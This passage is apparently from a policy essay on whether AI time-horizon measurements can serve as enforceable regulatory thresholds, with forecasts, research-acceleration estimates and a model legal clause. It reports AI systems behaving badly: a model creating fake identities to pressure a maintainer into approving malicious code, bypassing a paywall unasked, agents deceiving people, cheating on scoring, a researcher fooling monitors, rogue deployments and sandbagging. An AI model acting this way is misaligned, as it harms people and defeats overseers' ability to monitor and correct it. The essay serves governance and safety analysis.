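METR used the bootstrap to generate many plausible pairs of a current horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. It treated the model as 60 days older than it was, since OpenAI might have had equally capable models in-house before the release. It then projected each pair forward to April 2026 and took the 97.5th percentile of the results, which gave an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for the 50% horizon.

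A simplified version of the calculation shows how cautious this was. If h₀ is the starting horizon, d is the doubling time in months and m is the number of months since release, the forecast is

h = h₀ × 2^((m + 2)/d)

where the extra two months are the 60 days. April was about five months after the release. Starting from METR's estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, a seven-month doubling time gives 5 hours 24 minutes, and a four-month doubling time gives about nine hours. To get METR's upper bound, the true starting horizon would have to be about four hours and the doubling time four months.

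As a further margin, METR judged that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for either threat. It believed most reasonable versions of the forecast would stay below that.

### Why 20 hours seemed too little

A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half the time on tasks longer than that. METR's examples of such tasks included rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it and writing an efficient solver for a complicated form of tic-tac-toe. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, so the model would fail more than 20% of day-long tasks. Engineers would have to check its work, which alone would probably rule out a tenfold speed-up. Rogue replication would require even more reliability, because the model would have to avoid detection by police and fraud investigators.

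METR also expected agents to do worse in practice than on its tests. Earlier agents had solved many hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when they stocked a vending machine or organised a simple party. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts, including three by an early version of the model, at each of two software projects that METR thought would take a person more than 20 hours. One attempt did get noticeably further than GPT-5 had.

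This is a reasonable argument for low risk, but it doesn't show where high risk begins. METR estimated that the models' horizon might reach 20 hours, and judged that this was too short for a tenfold speed-up or rogue replication. It did not identify the horizon at which either becomes possible, which could be 25 hours or 500. A regulator could use the 20-hour figure to excuse weaker models from further assessment, but would need other evidence to justify a halt at 21 hours.

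The argument also depended on assumptions that measuring a time horizon can't confirm. OpenAI assured METR that it had not suppressed the model's abilities, but METR did not verify this independently. METR's forecast excluded exceptional breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power. METR did not assess misuse, help with weapons or persuasion, so its conclusion did not cover them.

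### What happened after the forecast

In February 2026, two months before the forecast's date, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This was close to the upper bound, but the forecast was about OpenAI's models, and Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's. METR's June estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to far higher, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating.

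By then METR no longer trusted measurements above 16 hours on its suite, so it couldn't check whether a model had reached the 20-hour level using the tasks on which it had based that level. The best public models reached 27 hours in November, but on a different suite, so nobody knows when, or whether, they passed 20 hours on the old one.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, assessed danger differently, using access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and private information about how these companies used them. According to METR, the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust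 rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Starting a few hidden agents inside a company is much easier than surviving for months outside it, so these findings don't contradict METR's judgement about rogue replication. But METR studied the companies in February and March, when the best published horizon was about 12 hours. Internal models may have been stronger, but a law that required precautions only at horizons of 20 hours or more could still have come too late for this smaller danger.

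The agents' abilities were also very uneven. On MirrorCode, a test METR developed with Epoch AI, agents have to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They completed programs that would take people weeks. The work is quite similar to rebuilding a Flash game, one of METR's examples of a task beyond 20 hours. Yet the agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions. A rogue model would need these skills, and its time horizon on checkable software tasks could grow a lot without any improvement in them.

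METR has since moved away from using task length as the main indicator of potential harm. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining whether a company's internal AI agents could get away with causing serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up capability growth inside the company.

### From longer tasks to faster research

The connection between horizons and research speed already looked weak in early 2025. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced developers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed AI had made them faster. The leading models had horizons of about an hour at the time, but METR found little or no benefit even on short tasks.

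That result is now out of date. METR reported on newer data in February 2026, but by then many developers did not want to do part of their work without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up, but it could not reliably say by how much.

Estimates for AI companies disagree too. Kwa (2026) inferred from the eightfold increase in merged code at Anthropic that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the analysis. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview, but *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the research group Redwood Research, gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55.

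Surveys of a company's own staff are weak evidence for a regulator. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

METR's assessment at Anthropic that autumn was a more thorough attempt. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's estimate that the pace of progress had doubled applies only to well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

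The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index of AI ability (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. A regulator that tested only released models might therefore have missed the acceleration.

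### Has the tenfold speed-up already happened?

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to the speed-up it would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose that these normally contribute equally, as in Anthropic's own example. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these two also matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of researchers' output, so tripling it requires nine times the output. For an overall acceleration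 of s,

researcher speed-up = (2s − 1)²

The table applies this formula to several of METR's figures.

| Basis for the estimate | Overall acceleration | Researcher speed-up required |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of METR's range | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Index, with all developers' models | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Index, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 | 7.8 |
| METR's overall judgement | 2 | 9 |
| High end of METR's range | 3 | 25 |

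These figures assume that AI caused all of the acceleration. If it caused 80% of a doubling, the required speed-up falls from nine to about seven. Cotra's own range is four to nine, which rises to roughly ten after accounting for faster research using up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

Under this formula, a tenfold speed-up of researchers gives an overall acceleration of 2.08 times. METR's 2025 danger level is therefore almost the same as the doubling in Anthropic's current safety framework, though METR's range extends well above and below that. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

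If Cotra is right, METR was probably correct that a horizon below 20 hours was too short for this threat, but one of its reasons looks doubtful. METR had expected a tenfold speed-up to require nearly full automation of engineering, and in its autumn assessment it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. But researchers who work closely with AI may be able to speed up a great deal even if AI can't do that work alone, and a time horizon doesn't measure how well people and models work together.

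Outsiders cannot settle the question because of Anthropic's redactions. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

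A company's public summary can differ from its private view when the threshold is close. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

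Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

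Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, sounded less cautious a month later. In a Financial Times interview published in Arabic as *DeepMind: Our AI Models Develop Themselves* (Morris, 2026), he said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Google may have changed its view, or the interview and the October report may refer to different kinds of help. The contrast with Anthropic may also come from differences in the models, in how staff use them or in how each company measures progress. A threshold in hours would capture only the differences in the models.

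### Short tasks can do serious harm

A model with a very short time horizon can still be dangerous because of what it knows. Suppose someone trying to make a biological weapon asks why a laboratory step keeps failing. A specialist might answer in five minutes, so on METR's scale this is a five-minute task. The scale counts the specialist's working time but not the years of training behind the answer. The would-be attacker lacks that training, and the model could make up for it.

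Short tasks can also become dangerous when they are done at scale. If a tailored fraudulent email takes a person ten minutes to write, a million of them would take about 83 working years. METR would still count them as ten-minute tasks because it doesn't add up separate jobs, even though dividing the work this way doesn't reduce the harm to victims.

Even very capable models can do harm through actions that would take a person little time. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a test by the UK AI Security Institute and used them to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. In another case, Claude got around a paywall to download vote totals from the US state of Georgia during an internal statistics project, although nobody had asked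 it to. Both incidents were worrying because the model overstepped its limits and had access to systems outside the company.

### Long tasks need access and a motive

METR's Frontier Risk Report considers whether agents are capable of harmful actions, whether they would attempt them and whether the attempt could succeed despite safeguards. The risk of a particular harm from a model acting on its own can be written as

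P(harm) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(succeeds despite safeguards, if it tries)

A time horizon is mainly evidence about the first factor. If a longer horizon raises that factor from 40% to 60% and better monitoring halves the third, the risk falls by a quarter. But the factors affect each other, since a more capable model may also be better at defeating its safeguards.

The evidence on agents' motives is mixed. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. This behavior is a problem for users, but it doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is planning to escape. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

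Safeguards can change much faster than a model's abilities. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning for hard tasks, so METR thought it would be very hard for them to evade the monitors as the researcher did. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the monitoring of internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. Such fixes can make a company's agents much less dangerous without changing their time horizons.

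This protection has limits. A person who misuses a model supplies the motive. If thieves copy a model's weights or its developer publishes them, whoever runs the copy can also remove the monitoring and give it internet access. A model with a long horizon may therefore be fairly safe inside one well-run company and very dangerous elsewhere, so its horizon is more useful for deciding how well to guard it than for judging how much harm it will do in its current setting.

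## How could a threshold in hours be written so that it can be enforced?

If a law uses a model's time horizon to decide how well its developer must guard it, the law has to spell out what the developer, the tester and the regulator must do. Existing safety frameworks are a poor guide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the best got 34%. Their thresholds often use words like "severe" without a measurable condition, and companies promise only that they "may consider" important steps. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major regulatory framework sets out in measurable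 terms what risk is acceptable or how to verify compliance.

### A model clause

The clause below covers one field and uses a 40-hour working week as its threshold. "The Agency" stands for whichever public body the legislature chooses.

1. A developer must have every general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations tested before anyone outside the team that built it uses it, and every three months while it remains in use.
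2. If the model's time horizon for software engineering and AI research is 40 hours or more, the developer must submit the model to the Agency for a full examination.
3. "Time horizon" means the length of task that the model completes half of the time without human help, measured in the working time of a reference expert. It does not mean the time for which the model runs.
4. A reference expert is a professional with about five years' experience in the field who is new to the project and works without AI tools.
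5. The Agency keeps the task suite and sets the method of estimation. It appoints an independent tester and charges the developer for the test.
6. The tester must try at least three scaffolds, including the developer's own, and use the highest result. It may spend as much on each attempt as the reference expert would earn for the task.
7. The tester must repair and rerun any task on which the model exploited the scoring. If the remaining cases decide whether the model reaches 40 hours, the model counts as having reached it.
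8. If the 95% confidence interval includes 40 hours, the model counts as having reached it.

Paragraph 1 uses compute only to decide which models need a test. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes compute thresholds as useful for this kind of pre-screening, but the threshold has to be low. In its example, a model that answers in one pass might need 10²⁶ training operations to reach an ability that a model making many attempts at each answer reaches with only 10²⁴. Most models above 10²⁴ would need only a short first round of testing, because a model that fails most two-hour tasks is very unlikely to have a 40-hour horizon.

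The clause names both the field and the suite so that a company can't submit figures from another kind of work, such as the internal projects on which Naam found much shorter horizons. A law on cyberattacks would need its own suite and number of hours.

The reference expert resembles the people METR has already timed, so the Agency could reuse many of METR's durations. If experts who work without AI become too hard to find, the Agency could instead let experts use the tools available in a fixed year.

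The spending rule caps the cost of a test. At $143.61 an hour, an expert would earn $5,744 for a 40-hour task. Six attempts at each of 50 such tasks, with each of three scaffolds, would cost at most about $5.2 million. The real cost would probably be much lower, since successful runs usually cost far less than the expert would.

Under paragraph 7, no one has to decide whether cheating counts as a success or a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was well below 40 hours when cheating counted as a failure and far above it when cheating counted as a success. The model would count as having reached 40 hours until the tester had a better result.

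The tester also needs enough staff to meet a deadline. METR says it can't promise to cover every notable release, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon. In its 2025 advice to the US government, METR pointed out that slow testing delays access to a harmless model and leaves a dangerous one unsecured for longer.

A statutory tester should be free to publish the horizon, its interval and the verdict without the developer's consent. METR had less freedom in its assessment at Anthropic. It could disclose that the company had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, but not the evidence itself.

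### Who pays for a wide confidence interval?

Confidence intervals for leading models are so wide that many will include the threshold. A threshold of eight hours, for example, lies between the central estimates for two Anthropic models and within both confidence intervals. On the January suite, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes (2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes), and Cotra gives about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) for Opus 4.6. The last column of the table shows the central estimate at which duties would begin if other models' intervals had the same proportions as those for these two models.

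| Decision rule | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Duties begin at a central estimate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The central estimate decides | Exempt | Covered | 8 hours |
| The regulator must prove the model is above the line | Exempt | Exempt | 15 to 18 hours |
| The developer must prove the model is below the line | Covered | Covered | 1.5 to 3.5 hours |

If the regulator has to prove that a model is over the threshold, the public bears the risk that a dangerous model goes unguarded, and the developer benefits from an imprecise test. Requiring the developer to prove that its model is under the threshold may make it pay for unnecessary precautions, but it also lets the developer gain from a more precise test. METR's larger task suite cut the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. With an eight-hour threshold, that would have raised the highest exempt central estimate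 from 1.8 to 3.5 hours, giving developers a good reason to help pay for the extra tasks.

Other regulated fields also specify who bears this burden. Under ISO 14253-1, an international standard for inspecting manufactured parts, measurement uncertainty counts against whichever side has to prove its case. A supplier must leave room for error when showing that a part is within its limits, and so must a customer when rejecting it. Under EU food rules, inspectors reject a batch for too much lead only if the result exceeds the limit beyond reasonable doubt, after allowing for measurement uncertainty. In these fields the uncertainty is usually a fraction of the limit. But the interval for Opus 4.6 spans about 13 months of progress, so the choice of who bears the burden of proof could shift the date on which duties begin by that long.

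A legislature can choose between the rules by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let M be the cost of missing a model that is above the line, N the cost of imposing duties on one that is below it, and p the chance that the model is above it. Imposing the duties is worthwhile when

p > N / (N + M)

If the errors follow a bell curve on a scale of doublings, p is roughly 17% for Opus 4.5 and 83% for Opus 4.6. If missing a model does ten times as much harm as imposing an unnecessary duty, the cut-off is 9% and the law should cover both models. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50% and the law should cover only Opus 4.6. If the duty is a ban, and a mistaken ban would do ten times as much harm as a missed model, the cut-off is 91% and the law should cover neither. The model clause puts the burden on developers because it requires only an examination.

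A simpler rule would use the central estimate and set the trigger below the level that worries lawmakers. Stelling and colleagues favour safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. The table estimates the chance of missing a model whose true horizon is exactly eight hours, using the upper half of each model's interval.

| Margin | Trigger | Chance of a miss, precision as for Opus 4.5 | Chance of a miss, precision as for Opus 4.6 |
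|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| One doubling | 4 hours | 5% | 21% |
| Two doublings | 2 hours | Under 0.1% | 6% |

At the current pace, each doubling of the margin makes the duties apply 3.6 months earlier and extends them to more models that are harmless. With a four-hour trigger, the law would cover Opus 4.5 but not GPT-5, which had a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger suite. A two-hour trigger would cover GPT-5 and also OpenAI's o3, whose horizon was one minute over the limit.

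These percentages leave out errors in the human working times. ErnestScribbler's possible error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it alone could use up a one-doubling margin. Growth between tests also uses up some of the margin. If a developer keeps improving a model at the current pace, its horizon grows 1.8-fold in the three months between tests, and would grow 3.2-fold if the law required a test only every six months.

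### Secret tasks and public scrutiny

Developers can train towards tasks they know about, as *How to game the METR plot* warns, so the Agency has to keep the tasks secret. But a developer will reasonably object to legal duties that depend on a test it can't inspect. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Nguyen and Fithian could find a flaw in METR's scale because METR had published its data, while ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible bias because the necessary data were not public.

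The Agency could publish most of what statisticians need without revealing the tasks. For each task, it could release the field, the human duration, the number and experience of the people it timed, and every model's passes and failures. The instructions and solutions would stay secret until the Agency retired the task. If a developer disputed a result, an expert bound to secrecy could inspect the tasks that decided it.

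The legislature should leave such details to the Agency, because a statute takes too long to amend. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) stresses that any threshold written into audit rules must be open to change. METR advised in 2025 that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology should lead work on formal standards for how and when developers measure dangerous abilities, including autonomy on long tasks. A sensible division is for the statute to fix the field, the number of hours, the success rate and the burden of proof, and for the Agency to set everything else in a published schedule.

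The choice of statistical method also affects which models cross the threshold. If the Agency fits all models' curves with one common slope, adding a new model to the data can slightly change the others' horizons, so an older model could cross the threshold just because a competitor released a new one. The Agency could prevent this by fixing the slope in advance from a set of older models.

Chance can also affect the measured horizon. On the same tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 122 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with METR's old testing software and 164 minutes with Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. METR compared five models and found a significant difference in average scores for only two, neither of them Sonnet 4.5, so much of the gap may be due to chance. A developer that asks for a second test should therefore have to accept the combined result of both, or it could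 keep asking for tests until it got a low result.

### Changing the suite without moving the line

An agency that controls the task suite could change which models the law covers without a vote, even by accident, because a new suite can change the measured time horizon of an unchanged model.

When statistical offices change the basket of goods in a price index, they link the old series to the new one by pricing both baskets for the same period. The Agency could similarly link two suites by running the same models on both. In the January figures, the five models from 2025 that METR measured on both suites had horizons 1.07 to 1.55 times as long on the new suite, with a geometric mean of 1.23. A trial conversion using that mean would turn an eight-hour threshold on the old suite into one of about 9.8 hours on the new suite.

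The new threshold depends on which models are used as the link. Including two early versions of GPT-4, whose horizons fell, gives a mean ratio of 0.96 and a new threshold of 7.7 hours. The 2025 models are the better choice because their horizons are closer to eight hours, but the Agency should name the linking models before it sees their results.

The Agency also has to compare the old and new suites while the old one can still measure the leading models. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models in January, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The law could require developers to preserve a few reference models for the Agency.

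Linking preserves the level of ability at which duties begin, even if the old suite had the wrong durations. If new timings show that the "40-hour" tasks take people 20 hours, the Agency should correct the durations and keep the threshold at 40 hours, because the legislature chose a length of human work. Conversion is appropriate when the mix of tasks has changed and neither mix is clearly more accurate. An update will usually both correct durations and change the mix, so the Agency should publish the effect of each change separately and give developers notice before the new figures take effect.

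### Models that hide their ability and models that stay inside

A model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning and concluded that sandbagging was unlikely. According to its summer 2025 progress report, METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", which made it more confident that the results were not misleading. A law could require both checks, give the tester access to the model's full reasoning, and make false answers on the checklist an offence.

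The tester should also compare the test results with the model's performance in the company's own work. If a model regularly completes 20-hour projects for staff but fails 10-hour test tasks, the tester should suspect sandbagging or a poorly suited scaffold. This comparison would not catch a model that sandbagged in both settings.

Testing a model only at release would be too late if the company had already used it internally for months. According to Cotra, for example, the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report comes from internal models. California requires large developers' frameworks to cover internal use, while *Beyond Training* criticises the EU AI Act's exceptions for internal deployment. The model clause therefore requires a test before anyone outside the team that built a model may use it. That team could still use an untested model to speed up its research, and the Agency would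 need other information from the company to detect this. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of figures such as how a company divides its computing power and how often AI systems subvert human control.

### Ban, joint criterion or trigger

A law could ban any model whose horizon exceeds a certain length. The best argument for a ban is that a company would have little room to argue once a model had crossed the line, whereas many current frameworks let managers decide whether to pause. But courts would probably demand strong proof before they enforced it. If the interval were as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, proving that a model is above 40 hours would require a central estimate of about 91 hours. The leading models would reach that estimate more than four months after they reached 40. The developer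 would have built the model by then, so the ban could only stop its use. It would also miss specialised systems, which *Frontier AI Auditing* warns may be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general tests.

Alternatively, the time horizon could be one criterion alongside breadth and autonomy, much as Aguirre's proposal combines several properties. Breadth could mean a 40-hour horizon in at least three of five named fields. Autonomy would need a separate test, such as how well a model adapts when its goals change halfway through a project, because a time horizon is already defined for work done without help. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) supports combining elements because doing so makes thresholds more specific, and because the same ability can be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another.

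The drawback is that the law would not cover a model that falls short on any one criterion. Suppose each of three tests misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, with independent errors. A law that requires all three would miss 27% of dangerous models and flag fewer than 1% of harmless ones. If any two were enough, it would miss about 3% and flag about 10%. The two-of-three rule fits the view of Chan and colleagues that different measures can make up for each other's weaknesses. In practice the errors would overlap, since a model that hides its ability on one test may do so on all of them.

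Much less depends on the time horizon when it is used to trigger closer examination, as in the model clause. A false alarm leads to some weeks of review and costs a few million dollars, so the legislature can set a generous margin. The examiners can then look at what the horizon leaves out, including the model's access to other systems, the company's safeguards and the effect on its research.

The objection to a trigger is that an examination may change nothing. Anthropic kept its two-to-eight-hour test when it weakened the consequences, and a legislature could do the same. The statute should therefore state what happens during an examination, for example that the developer may not give the model to more people or connect it to more systems until the Agency decides. The trigger would also soon stop separating the leading models from one another. At the current pace, the best public models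 will go from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported to 40 hours in about two months. If their intervals are proportionally as wide as the one for Opus 4.5, paragraph 8 of the clause already covers them. Once every leading model is above the threshold, the trigger would mainly catch cheaper models from developers that have never been through an examination.
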